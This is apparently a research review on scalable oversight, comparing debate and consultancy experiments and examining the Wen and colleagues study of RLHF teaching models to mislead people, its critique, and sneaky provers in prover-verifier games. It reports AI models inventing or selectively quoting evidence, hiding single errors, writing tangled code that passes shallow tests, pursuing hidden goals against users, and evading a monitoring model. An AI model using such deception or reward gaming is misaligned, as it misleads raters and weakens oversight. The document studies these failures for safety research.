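Both research teams read through the sessions that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled the causes. One verdict could have several.

| Cause | Michael and colleagues: consultancy | Michael and colleagues: debate | Khan and colleagues: consultancy | Khan and colleagues: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater never got the key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | – | 74% | – |
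| Honest expert used the evidence badly | 20% | 46% | 13% | 67% |
| Rater missed a clear argument or piece of evidence | 20% | 38% | 11% | 25% |
| Rater relied on a mistaken intuition | 24% | 29% | 3% | 5% |

In consultancy, the main problem was missing evidence. Suppose a consultant has to argue that Syme, from the earlier example, accepted his mission because he respected Tate. The consultant could quote genuine friendly exchanges between the two men and leave out the passage about the reward. To discover the omission, the rater would have to ask about money without knowing that the story mentions it. If the consultant then offers no such passage, the rater still can't tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it.

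Rhetoric was a much smaller factor. Michael and colleagues blamed style or emotional appeal for 8% of the wrong verdicts in consultancy (2 of 25). Khan and colleagues found that raters had trusted an incorrect consultant without any plausible evidence in 14% of cases. Most of the successful deceptions therefore gave the rater a reasonable case based on selected facts.

In a debate, an opponent who has read the same story can supply the missing passage. The remaining errors in debate came mostly from honest debaters who didn't supply it or raters who overlooked it. In a quarter of the wrong verdicts in Michael and colleagues' debates, the rater had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. The researchers argue that debate should become more accurate with better experts, because honest debaters will find the right quotations. They expect consultancy to become less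 accurate, because dishonest consultants will be better at hiding those quotations. But dishonest debaters would improve too, so we can't tell from the error counts alone whether debate would become more accurate.

Khan and colleagues' raters varied widely in how well they resisted incorrect consultants, but much less in how well they judged correct consultants or debates. This suggests that combining verdicts might help. When the researchers pooled several raters' verdicts on each question, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy in debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%, and accuracy in consultancy also rose.

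These results do not show that larger panels can overcome a persuasive wrong argument. Each rater saw a newly written transcript, with the consultant's answer again assigned at random, so a panel could include some raters whose consultant had defended the right answer. A test with GPT-4-Turbo as the rater is closer to everyone reading the same argument. Taking the majority of several verdicts raised its accuracy by about 4 percentage points in debate, but lowered it by up to half a point in consultancy. This is an unfavourable test of panels because repeated verdicts from one model share that model's weaknesses, but the result is what we would expect when rater error is systematic.

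### Choosing the most convincing of several drafts

For best-of-N sampling, Khan and colleagues used a model to score each of an expert's drafts. Like the rater, the model could not read the story. Each draft's score was the probability the model gave the expert's answer after reading it, and the rater saw the draft with the highest score. Gold labels were not used to choose the draft. In one example, two drafts argued that a story's narrator does not see a character named Gorb as a hero. The model gave this answer a probability of 99.98% after the first draft and 95.4% after the second, so the first ranked higher.

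As the number of drafts (N) increased, consultants defending wrong answers improved more than those defending correct ones, and the AI rater became less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained with RLHF already argue well for correct answers and badly for wrong ones, so selecting among drafts can improve the wrong side more. In their account, more drafts also give the model more chances to find a deceptive approach that works.

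The spread of the drafts could also matter. If their scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 16 will on average be about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. If scores for wrong-answer arguments vary three times as much as scores for correct-answer arguments, selection will raise them three times as much. Khan and colleagues found that scores for incorrect arguments varied much more, but they measured this in debates. There, unlike in consultancy, debaters defending correct answers gained more than their opponents as N increased, and accuracy rose. A wide spread of drafts is therefore not enough to explain the effect in consultancy.

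The difference is more likely due to the presence of an opponent. In a debate, a better-argued wrong answer faces a better-argued reply, and the honest side has more in the story to draw on. More persuasive debaters used more and longer verified quotations, which should favour whichever answer the text supports. When GPT-4-Turbo chose between drafts, it also rated the incorrect side less convincing with each round and the correct side more convincing. But additional rounds did not make AI raters more accurate overall, and the weaker ones became less accurate after the second round, so the experiment doesn't establish exactly how an opponent protects the rater.

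These trends also call for caution because GPT-4-Turbo both chose the drafts and judged the results, so the experts had optimised their arguments for the model that would rate them. When Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Base to choose the drafts instead, accuracy in debate was lower and increased less clearly with the debaters' persuasiveness.

They did not test different values of N with people, but they did compare weaker experts. In 519 judgements, people found Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 much less persuasive as consultants than GPT-4-Turbo, and accuracy differed less between sessions with correct and incorrect consultants. People were also less accurate when the two weaker models debated. Both results were in the same direction as those from AI raters, although the experts differed in general ability as well as persuasiveness.

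### What verified quotations contribute

Khan and colleagues tested the importance of quotations by having GPT-4-Turbo experts argue without quoting in one version and quote without arguing in another. An AI rater judged both. Without quotations, its accuracy fell in both consultancy and debate, because experts with the wrong answer could lie more easily. Its accuracy was highest with quotations alone, so adding the experts' arguments helped the incorrect side more than the correct one.

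The researchers kept the combination of argument and quotation because it is easier for people to read and closer to how people use language models. Their main results therefore apply when dishonest experts can select evidence but have difficulty inventing it. The false quotations about open-access journals in Wen and colleagues' experiment would have failed the check. Without a check, a dishonest expert could make up a different plot, and a rater with no access to the story could not find out.

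Checking quotations helps only if raters pay attention to the result. With its original instructions, the AI rater gave unverified quotations as much weight as verified ones. When Khan and colleagues changed the labels in finished transcripts, its accuracy stayed almost the same. After they told it to distrust unverified quotations, relabelling one side's quotations as unverified made that side much less convincing. Human raters seem to have needed less instruction. Of the 16 who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

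### Errors that an opponent cannot expose

In experiments with a hidden story, an honest expert can usually point to a passage that reveals the error. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described obfuscated arguments, in which the honest expert can't locate the error. A dishonest expert reaches a false conclusion through a long series of plausible steps. The honest expert may know that the conclusion is false, and so that at least one step is wrong, without knowing which.

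Suppose such an argument has 100 steps and only one is wrong, but it could be any of them. If the honest expert challenges one step, there is a 99% chance that step is sound. The rater then sees an objection fail and an opponent who can't explain what is wrong with the argument. Bob did not have this problem in the earlier debate about prime numbers because he could count the primes in each half of the range and always knew which figure to dispute. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a new form of debate intended to reduce the problem.

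Debate also offers less protection if both sides are wrong. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues always included the correct answer, so a rater who recognized that one expert was wrong would choose the correct answer. Elasky and Nakasako had AI raters judge pairs of computer programs written by GPT-5, and both programs in a pair could be wrong. The raters approved incorrect programs 30% of the time when they saw no arguments, 39% of the time after consultancy and 90% of the time after debate. The increase came mainly from cases in which both programs were wrong. This result concerns AI raters and code, but it shows that debate's advantage over consultancy can reverse when neither option is correct.

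### Raters who are not cut off from the facts

Raters depend on the expert when the story is hidden from them, but people who rate AI systems often have some knowledge or opinion of their own. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, which many already had firm views on. Debate still outperformed consultancy by 10%.

In their October 2026 study, Carro and colleagues removed the hidden text and relied instead on the knowledge gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and ordinary people. The experts wrote three turns of up to 100 words each. Each person judged only one session, so nobody could learn from earlier sessions how the experts behaved.

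The paper presents the 16-point rise in people's accuracy after debates, and the lack of one after consultancies, as evidence that debate helps and consultancy doesn't. These results are weaker evidence that debate is better than consultancy. The group that read debates started about 10 points less accurate than the consultancy group and finished 9 points more accurate. The reported percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, and with groups of this size, the 9-point difference could be due to chance. Even after a debate, 42% of people chose the false statement.

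Raters were right more often when they were highly confident, but they still made errors. Across this part of the study and one other, people who read debates gave the right verdict 61% of the time overall and 75% of the time when they were at least 85% confident. In Khan and colleagues' debates with finished transcripts, verdicts given with at least 75% confidence were right 94% of the time. The verified quotations may explain some of this difference, since a real passage from the story gives a rater a better reason to be sure than an expert's confident assertion.

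Carro and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 as a rater, and it could already answer most of the questions correctly. Its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancy (p = 0.041). The researchers also instructed it to start with either a true or a false belief about each subject. Consultancy reduced its accuracy from 92% to 75% when it started with true beliefs, and raised it by a smaller amount, from 11% to 21%, when it started with false ones.

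In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 participants each discussed four decisions with an AI model. In two of the decisions, chosen at random, the model had a hidden goal that worked against the participant. It might try to make the participant hire the weaker of two candidates, choose an investment fund with a high fee for the broker, present a risky business strategy to a board, or give a coding assistant access to their entire home folder. Participants could read the relevant information themselves, such as the candidates' profiles or the funds' expected returns.

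In 65.4% of cases, participants made the decision that the adviser, Gemini 3 Flash, was steering them toward. This is higher than the rates for dishonest consultants, but it measures something slightly different. The study had no group that decided without an adviser, so the figure includes people who would have made the same choice anyway, some perhaps because they preferred the bold strategy. Participants also had less reason for suspicion than raters in a consultancy experiment, who know that half of the consultants are defending a wrong answer.

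Some participants could receive private warnings from a second model that followed the conversation, and the adviser persuaded them only 30.4% of the time. The second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was weaker than the adviser and could not read its private reasoning or block its messages. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues found that a model's criticism could help people notice errors in summaries that other people had written to mislead.

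The warnings also made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to take good advice from an honest adviser. In the hiring task, the second model often wrongly flagged an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as manipulation. The warnings reduced the dishonest adviser's success by only 19 points in that task, a drop that was not statistically significant, compared with 38 to 45 points in the other tasks.

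## Does ordinary training for approval produce convincing wrong answers?

A dishonest consultant defends a wrong answer because an experimenter assigned it. Developers who train a model for approval don't assign it answers, but the model may still learn to defend wrong ones convincingly. The main test of this is a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues. After RLHF, their models were hardly any better at the tasks, but people accepted many more of their wrong answers. In 2025, three other researchers found that during training on the reading questions, the model was not given most of each text and the reward model was given none of it. This makes the reading results weak evidence about well-run training, though the programming results are less affected.

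### Intended and unintended sophistry

Before this experiment, researchers who wanted to study misleading models usually made them misleading on purpose, which is called intended sophistry. Wen and colleagues write that an experimenter can do this through the reward, the fine-tuning examples, or the prompt. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues studied flattery by language models under natural prompts, but instructed the model to deceive in their tests with people. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write subtly vulnerable code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt, and Denison and colleagues designed rewards to be easy to exploit.

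Training also goes wrong unintentionally, but the results often fool nobody, as with the unreadable summaries that earned high ROUGE scores. Wen and colleagues wanted a case that was unintended and also misled people, so any trick that raised the reward had to work on people too.

The experiment's value depends on the deception being unintended. Few doubt that a model can mislead people when told to lie. Sceptics doubt that it would happen by accident, and only an experiment with ordinary training can test that. Wen and colleagues describe their training process as "a standard RLHF pipeline". The distinction also matters in practice because a detector that caught planted deception almost perfectly did little better than chance on their models. If the training process left the model no option but to bluff, the experiment would be much closer to the studies of deliberate deception it was meant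 to improve on.

### Three kinds of reward

Wen and colleagues used models with 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. For the QuALITY reading questions, they fine-tuned Llama 2 on 531 answers and arguments from the debate experiments by Michael and colleagues. For programming, they fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder on correct solutions to problems from APPS, a collection of algorithmic programming exercises. APPS problems have an average of 34 tests each, which check the program's output for a given input. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test.

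They then trained both models with proximal policy optimisation, the usual algorithm for RLHF at the time, and tried two rewards on the reading questions. The task-specific reward came from a model trained on 8,525 examples to predict whether a rater would accept an answer and its argument. The raters' verdicts came from the experiments by Khan and colleagues. The general reward came from a model trained on 38,716 preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt and vote for the better of two models' answers.

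For programming, there was no large collection of human verdicts to learn from. In a pilot study, raters mostly judged a program by writing a few simple tests for it, 2.4 on average, so the researchers gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest APPS tests for the problem and 0 if it did not. They counted a test as simple if many programs from the model before RLHF passed it. The rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with those of human raters, which was nearly as high as the correlation between two human raters (0.63) and higher than the correlation between human verdicts and true correctness (0.49).

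### The human study

Thirty-five people recruited through the freelancing site Upwork judged the reading answers, with the full text in front of them and three minutes per question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests they wrote. Wen and colleagues had hired 45 readers and 20 students, but dropped those who did badly in a trial round, including readers who agreed blindly with the model and students who wrote careless tests. The remaining raters were probably harder to mislead than an unselected group.

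Each group judged answers to 250 questions from the model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced an answer. No rater judged the same question twice. Raters stated their confidence that an answer was correct on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. "Not sure" therefore counted as a rejection. An argument could create a false positive just by moving a rater from "not sure" to 75%.

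| Task and reward | Change in approval | Error rate, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, raters ended up wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin, even though they could consult the text.

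With the general reward, practically all of the additional approvals went to wrong answers. Approval rose by 9.4 points, rater errors rose by 7.4, and correctness fell by 1.8. Out of every 100 answers, let *a* be the number that are right, *R* the number of right answers that raters approve, and *W* the number of wrong answers that they approve. Approval is *R* + *W*. Errors are the approved wrong answers and the rejected right ones, or *W* + (*a* − *R*). The sum of approval and errors is 2*W* + *a*, so *W* rose by (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.3, and *R* rose by the remaining 0.1.

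The same calculation works for the other two rewards if we assume correctness didn't change, which is close to what Wen and colleagues report. In programming, raters approved about 14 more wrong programs per 100 and no more right ones. With the task-specific reward, they approved about 11 more wrong answers and 5 fewer right ones. Better explanations of correct answers can't account for these results.

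The size of the effect is less certain. The false positive rate comes only from questions the model got wrong both before and after training, and the sampling plan included about 100 of these per comparison. With one verdict per answer, a difference of 24 points has a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way. Wen and colleagues also tested whether individual raters made more errors after RLHF. The p-value was 0.003 for each of the reading rewards but 0.049 for programming, which had only ten raters.

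Raters also became more confident in some of their mistakes. On the reading questions, they more often gave wrong answers 100% confidence after the model was trained with RLHF. On the programming problems, the increase was mainly in ratings of 75% confidence, perhaps because the students knew that a program that looks right can still contain a bug.

### What changed in the arguments and programs

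The models already invented evidence before RLHF, but they did it badly. In the example about open-access journals, the earlier version defended the same wrong answer with general remarks about publishers attracting more submissions and collecting more fees. After training, the model produced the quotations full of figures that convinced the rater. In another case reported by Wen and colleagues, a rater complained that some of the earlier version's evidence was nonsense and some supported the other answer.

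After RLHF, some of the evidence the model cited was real but selective. One question asked whether the Belphins, the rulers of Earth in a science fiction story, were robots or an alien race. The model wrongly chose the alien race both before and after RLHF, and quoted the story each time. A rater noticed that the quotation it gave before RLHF did not rule out robots. The quotations it gave after RLHF persuaded a rater that it had provided "the evidence needed".

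The arguments also became more consistent. Before training, the model sometimes explained at length why one answer was right and then chose the other. Raters reasonably treated this as a warning that its answer was unreliable. After training, the model argued for one answer throughout, which removed that warning, and its mistakes about cause and effect were harder to spot.

The programs changed in a similar way. Incorrect programs from before RLHF usually failed the first test a rater wrote, while those from after it could pass all three to five of the rater's tests. Incorrect programs after RLHF also had fewer helper functions (named blocks that do one part of the job) and higher cyclomatic complexity (the number of separate paths through a program). In one pair, the program from before RLHF passed 58.1% of the official tests and the one from after it passed only 32.6%, but the rater rejected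 the first and approved the second. The first program's clear structure made a missing condition easy to see. The second had such tangled loops and branches that the rater gave up on reading it, wrote three tests, and approved it when it passed them all.

The later programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that raters look for first. In one problem, the program had to determine whether a cinema clerk who starts with no change can serve everyone in a queue. The earlier program looked up the notes of the previous two customers without checking that there were any, and the rater spotted this at once. The later program was also wrong, but it had no such obvious flaw and passed five of the rater's tests.

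Wen and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to predict and exploit the raters' tests. A simpler explanation also fits. Training gave full reward to any program that handled two simple inputs, and raters also tested simple inputs, so a program that handled little else would earn full reward and pass the raters' tests. That is still a failure of training for approval, but it doesn't require the models to have learned anything about people.

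### Rater effort and a correct reward

Raters could have made more errors on outputs from after RLHF because they were trying less hard. The programming task provides good evidence against this. Raters spent an average of 558 seconds on programs from after RLHF and 540 on those from before it, and they wrote slightly more tests, with more variety, for the post-RLHF programs. The evidence from the reading task is weaker. Wen and colleagues point out that raters used the full three minutes for both versions, but time spent can't show a difference in effort when everyone reaches the limit.

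Another possibility is that reinforcement learning makes models more misleading whatever the reward. To test this, Wen and colleagues trained both models again, rewarding the reading model only for choosing the right answer and the programming model only for passing every official test. People then judged the results for 160 of the 250 questions. This time correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the imperfect rewards.

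The programming result is more informative than the reading result. Raters became more confident and better calibrated on the programs, as they should when programs really improve. On the reading questions, the reward ignored the argument, so the arguments stayed poor and many raters chose "not sure", which counted as rejection. This partly explains the low false positive rate on those questions. Still, the control makes it unlikely that the training algorithm alone caused the increase in convincing errors, which depended on what was rewarded.

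### The missing stories

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll argue that serious bugs may explain much of the original result. They had planned to extend the experiment by replacing human feedback with AI feedback, but they noticed something odd when they ran the original code and wrote a critique instead. They posted it, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, in December 2025, and it was later included in the blog track of the 2026 ICLR conference.

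They first reproduced the central pattern when training with the general reward. The reward model's score rose while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Before any RLHF, the fine-tuned model that Wen and colleagues released already answered B to 88.5% of the questions. The original team had not known about this.

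A model that always answers B is right about half the time if the correct answers are split evenly between A and B. It resembles a consultant assigned a side by coin toss. It defends B regardless of which answer it finds more plausible, so training can improve only its defence.

Chandna and colleagues traced the problem to the length of the input. The version of Llama 2 in the experiment could process at most 4,096 tokens, somewhat less than an average QuALITY text, but the code cut the text to 482 tokens, roughly the first tenth of an average story. They gave GPT-4o each question with the full and the shortened story, and asked whether the shortened one contained enough to settle the answer. GPT-4o judged it insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. These are a model's estimates, but GPT-4o answered 95% and 92% of the questions correctly with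 the full text.

These figures limit how accurate an honest model could have been. If it answered correctly whenever the shortened text was sufficient, about 12% of the time, and guessed otherwise, it would be right on 12% plus half of the remaining 88%, or 56%. The model started at about 52%. Unless the wording of the options gave the answer away, it could gain only about four percentage points by reading more carefully, and it had much more to gain from arguing better.

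The reward model received even less information. Its input contained the question, the two options, the chosen answer and the argument, but none of the story, so it could not tell a real quotation from an invented one. The task-specific reward model had the same limitation when Wen and colleagues first trained it on human verdicts. The raters who gave those verdicts had not read the stories either, but they had verified quotations, and some of them heard two sides debate.

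So the model was trained to get high scores from a reward model that could not check its answers, and it usually could not determine the correct answer itself. Readers had little chance of noticing that the stories had been shortened, because Wen and colleagues' paper does not mention it or give the reason, although its summary of the training data lists only the question and answer options as input.

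### Training with the full stories

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward and gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. Llama 2 could not process texts of this length, so they switched to Llama 3.1, a newer model with 8 billion parameters and a context window of 128,000 tokens. They also had the new model reason before answering, whereas the original had to name its answer before justifying it. Finally, they gave the reward model new instructions, based on those of Khan and colleagues, to judge whether the answer was correct and to distrust quotations that an automatic check had not verified.

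To isolate the effect of the missing story text, they ran a third version with the new model and instructions but the old inputs. The policy again received only the start of each story, and the reward model received none of it.

| Experiment | Model | Story available | Reasoning before answer | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Llama 2 | Opening for the policy, nothing for the reward model | No | about 52% → 50% |
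| Chandna and colleagues, all changes | Llama 3.1 | Full story for both | Yes | 49% → 72% |
| Chandna and colleagues, old inputs | Llama 3.1 | Opening for the policy, nothing for the reward model | Yes | little better than guessing at the end |

With all the changes, the reward and accuracy rose together, and the model stopped favouring one letter. Accuracy during training rose from 36% to 70%, but part of that gain came from the model learning to finish its answers. It had sometimes run out of space before answering, which is why it started below what a model that always picks one of two options should score. Finishing more answers can't take a model from guessing to 72%, so it must also have learned to use the stories.

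As the last two rows show, training made the policy much more accurate when both models had the full text, but barely changed its accuracy when they didn't. This is strong evidence that accuracy stayed flat in the original experiment because of the inputs, not because RLHF generally tends to reward style over truth.

The third version also counts against the claim, in Chandna and colleagues' summary, that the missing information was entirely responsible for the reward hacking, which they define as the reward rising while accuracy falls. This version kept the old inputs, so the information was still missing, but the reward hacking was gone. Either the newer model or the new instructions must have removed it, and the researchers did not test these separately. They acknowledge this in the body of the critique, and argue that either explanation would make the original result look fragile, since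 a change of model or a modest gain in realism was enough to remove it.

That argument has some merit, but the critics define reward hacking strictly. Accuracy fell by only 1.8 points in the original experiment, and Wen and colleagues were mainly concerned that approval could rise without any improvement in accuracy, as it would if a model learned to score better while its accuracy stayed near 50%. A model can therefore avoid reward hacking in the critics' sense and still become better at defending wrong answers.

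No people judged the arguments from the new training runs, so the effect on raters is unknown. The model was still wrong 28% of the time, and those errors could have become more persuasive. Even then, developers might be better off. Suppose the false positive rate had risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original experiment with the general reward. Raters would have approved about 24 wrong answers per 100 when the model was 49% accurate, and about 20 when it was 72% accurate. The total would have fallen because the model gave far fewer wrong answers, even though raters approved a larger share of them.

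Chandna and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one of the three rewards and did not repeat the human study. They had an academic budget, and each run with full stories needed eight high-end graphics processors for about three days. They did not retrain a model with the task-specific reward, but they expect it to have the same problems. That is reasonable, because its reward model never received the stories.

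### The programming results after the critique

The programming experiment also shortened its inputs, though less severely. Its code limited problem descriptions to 384 tokens, and Chandna and colleagues estimate that this cut 30% to 35% of them short. A shortened description may leave out a condition that a correct program has to meet. The model's own programs had the same limit, and some reference solutions were longer than that.

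Both limits could have made the programs harder to read. A program that exceeds the length limit is cut off and probably fails its tests, so training would favour compact code over neat code with many helper functions. A model that has seen only part of a problem might also add branches to cover conditions it has to guess at. The tangled programs would then be a by-product of the limits rather than of training for approval.

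The whole effect is much harder to explain this way. About two thirds of the descriptions were complete, so the model could usually have learned to write correct programs, and training the control on the true reward did improve correctness. The complaint that the reward model lacked necessary information doesn't apply here, since the two-test rule involved running the actual program. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if the limits accounted for most of the effect, but they did not retrain a programming model to find out.

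The programming experiment has a different weakness as a test of standard RLHF. Wen and colleagues wrote the reward rule themselves and made it shallow on purpose, to match their raters' habits. The rule agreed closely with the student raters' verdicts, which is a good defence, since a reward model trained on those verdicts would probably have learned something similar. The experiment shows that when raters check only simple cases, training on an imitation of their checks produces programs that pass simple cases and fail on others. The raters then approve many of these programs, even with ten minutes and the freedom to write any test they like.

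### The reply

In a reply that Chandna and colleagues included in the same post, Wen and the other researchers stand by their claim that the deception was unintended. They say they did not prompt the models to deceive anyone, fine-tune them on deceptive examples or explicitly reward deception. They wanted to study how flawed supervision affects people, so they needed flawed rewards. Some flaws were artificial, like the two-test rule, and others came from real human preferences. They describe the experiment as a model organism, a term from biology that AI researchers use for a system built to exhibit a problem so that they can study it.

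They also dispute the idea that using an exploitable reward makes the result intentional. Reward models trained on human preferences can be exploited, and so can automatic scores such as ROUGE, yet nobody would say that every developer who uses them intends to produce a deceptive model. They argue that the effect on people counts as unintended because the flaws in the rewards differed enough from the weaknesses of human raters. The reading reward lacked information, but the models ended up persuading people with selective evidence. The programming reward imitated raters with little time for testing, but the models ended up producing obscure programs that passed the tests people wrote.

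They make two points about realism. First, popular software for reinforcement learning, including trlx, the library they used, commonly cuts inputs to a fixed length. The largest AI companies may have enough computing power to train on long texts, but many others may not. Second, they left the story out of the task-specific reward model's input to imitate real supervision, in which people with limited time cannot check every answer against a long article. Earlier experiments on debate had withheld the story from raters for the same reason. The omission was not meant to put the reward model at an unfair disadvantage.

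Finally, they regard intention as a matter of degree. They accept that people may disagree about where to draw the line, and they think it is worth studying how details such as shortened inputs affect whether human raters are deceived.

The reply argues convincingly that the sophistry was unintended. The original paper defines intended sophistry as sophistry that the experimenter deliberately guides the model towards, and there is no sign that anyone did. The reply is less convincing about whether the setup was realistic. A developer who cuts inputs to save memory will lose the end of some long documents, but in this training set almost nine questions in ten had become unanswerable, and most developers would want to fix that as soon as they noticed. The comparison with busy raters is also imperfect, because the raters in the human study had three minutes to search the text, while the reward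 model used in their place had no text to search.

The two sides are therefore partly arguing about different claims. Wen and colleagues have good evidence that models can become much better at misleading people without anyone asking them to. For the reading questions, the critique shows that this happened under conditions in which the model could hardly learn to answer correctly, and that the original paper had presented those conditions as standard practice. The human verdicts remain valid, because people did read those arguments with the text beside them and did approve more of the wrong ones.

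The reading experiment is also still informative about the narrower situation where a model faces questions it cannot answer and a reward that cannot detect bluffing. Shortening the story creates that situation, and so would asking a question too hard for both the model and its raters.

### Other evidence on training for approval

Nobody appears to have repeated the human study since the critique came out, with or without full stories. A useful repeat would train a model that has enough information to answer correctly, then ask people to judge its remaining errors. Without one, it is hard to say how much of the 24-point rise in false positives would replicate.

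Even as critics, Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in deployed systems. They attribute those cases to feedback from users, who react to answers as they please, rather than to ordinary RLHF, in which hired annotators rate answers. The distinction is important, but the experiment by Wen and colleagues doesn't fit neatly into either category, because its general reward model was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena users.

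*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides related evidence by comparing how often a model used four kinds of language before and after RLHF. All four can mislead without being outright lies: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means creating a false impression with true statements. After training, more than 80% of the model's responses received the top satisfaction rating of 5, an increase of 48% from the baseline. On a benchmark called Marketplace, all four kinds became more common.

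This supports the idea that satisfaction and honesty can diverge during RLHF. But satisfaction ratings don't measure whether answers are correct, and counts of weasel words don't measure what readers believed. The study by Wen and colleagues is still unusual because it counted both the errors of a model trained for approval and the people who accepted them.

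## What do models learn when they are trained directly to convince?

Models trained to convince learn to make mistakes their rater can't detect. A model trained against a small mathematics checker learned to hide one error among correct steps. Other models, trained against a juror with no access to the case file, learned to invent evidence. A model rated by a weaker language model learned to write as if the rater had already approved its answer. Of these outputs, researchers have shown people only the mathematics solutions with hidden errors, and that pilot study was flawed.

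### The sneaky prover

The hidden errors come from a project meant to make solutions easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first rewarded a model only for correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems. The model began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and its text eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge a solution became slower and less accurate.

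Their remedy was a game between a prover, which writes solutions, and a verifier, a smaller model that scores them. In the main run, the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. The prover is prompted to be either helpful or sneaky. In the helpful role it is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that convince it. The sneaky role is meant to expose the verifier's weaknesses so that the next verifier can learn from them.

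The game runs in rounds:

1. The verifier trains on correct and incorrect solutions from earlier provers and learns to score the correct ones higher. This step needs gold labels.
2. The prover trains against the new verifier in both roles. In the main run, the researchers stopped when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones.
3. Some of the new solutions join the examples for the next verifier, and both models return to their starting point.

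The reward depends on how a solution compares with others for the same problem. If the verifier scores four of the sneaky prover's solutions 2, 1, 0 and −1, the average is 0.5, and the scores relative to it are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. If the first solution is wrong, as the sneaky prover's solutions are meant to be, it earns 1.5. If the second happens to be correct, it earns −0.5. The other two are below average and earn −1 each, whether they are right or wrong. An unconvincing wrong solution is therefore penalized more than a mildly convincing correct one, which pushes the prover to become convincing first and wrong second.

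The researchers also tried the opposite priority, giving a sneaky prover a fixed penalty for every correct solution and otherwise rewarding it with the verifier's score. The prover quickly learned to be wrong but became convincing more slowly, and its solutions kept a distinctive style that even a very small model could recognise. The researchers suspect that a verifier trained on such examples learns to spot the style instead of the errors.

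With the first reward, the errors became harder to find. Late in the first round, sneaky solutions still contained several obvious mistakes. In one problem, John spends three hours in total on three exams. The first takes him 45 minutes and the second takes twice as long, so the correct answer for the third is 45 minutes. The sneaky solution adds 45 and 90 to get 110, converts three hours into 150 minutes, and subtracts to get 33.

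Three rounds later, a solution about two flatmates sharing the cost of paint contains only one error. It correctly adds up the rooms to get 1,150 square feet, but divides by the 400 square feet that a gallon covers and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. That rounds up to four gallons rather than three, so each flatmate pays $100 instead of $75. When GPT-4 rated short portions of many sneaky solutions, the worst portion scored very low in every round, but the average portion improved, which means the flaw was still detectable but more of the text around it was sound.

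People caught fewer of the sneaky solutions with each round too, although they judged a fairly high share correctly. The evidence is weak, as Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge. It comes from a pilot study in which 10 people had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. Fatigue could explain the decline, but practice couldn't, because it should have made people better. The same decline would appear if people simply became more willing to approve solutions, because nearly all the sneaky ones were wrong. A better study, with 75 people and 15,983 judgements of randomly assigned solutions, left out the sneaky prover. In that study, people judged the helpful prover's solutions from later rounds faster and more accurately.

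A sneaky prover's errors are intended sophistry, since it is both instructed and rewarded to make them. The researchers also trained a prover with no assigned role, rewarded only for the verifier's score, which is much closer to ordinary training for approval. In the early rounds, fewer than 20% of its answers ended up correct, even though the verifier had been trained on gold labels. The prover took longer to exploit later verifiers, and some of the larger ones remained robust for 8,000 training steps. In the same flawed pilot, people's accuracy on this prover's solutions did not differ significantly between rounds.

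### Separating the answer from the explanation

Training the helpful prover to write checkable solutions made it less accurate. It solved about 60% of the test problems, compared with about 80% for a model trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, February 2026) attributes the loss to asking one model to be both correct and easy to check. In its version of the game, a solver trains only for correct answers. A second model, the translator, rewrites each solution so that the verifier can check it, without changing the answer.

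This changes what counts as success. Kirchner and colleagues wanted a prover that is always right and always accepted, and a verifier that rejects every wrong solution from any prover of the same kind. Kim and Lee ask only that the verifier accept the translator's solutions when they are right and reject all wrong ones, since the solver may make mistakes and a faithful translator has to keep them.

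The translator therefore writes explanations for wrong answers even in its honest role. If its translation of a wrong answer scores above average, it receives a penalty that grows with the score, which discourages it from being too convincing. But a below-average score brings a flat penalty of 2 points, which is larger than any penalty for an above-average score in the groups of four that Kim and Lee used. The translator thus has little incentive to make a wrong answer look doubtful.

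In its sneaky role, the translator receives the correct answer and is rewarded for a convincing proof of a different one, so it no longer has to solve the problem to guarantee that its answer is wrong.

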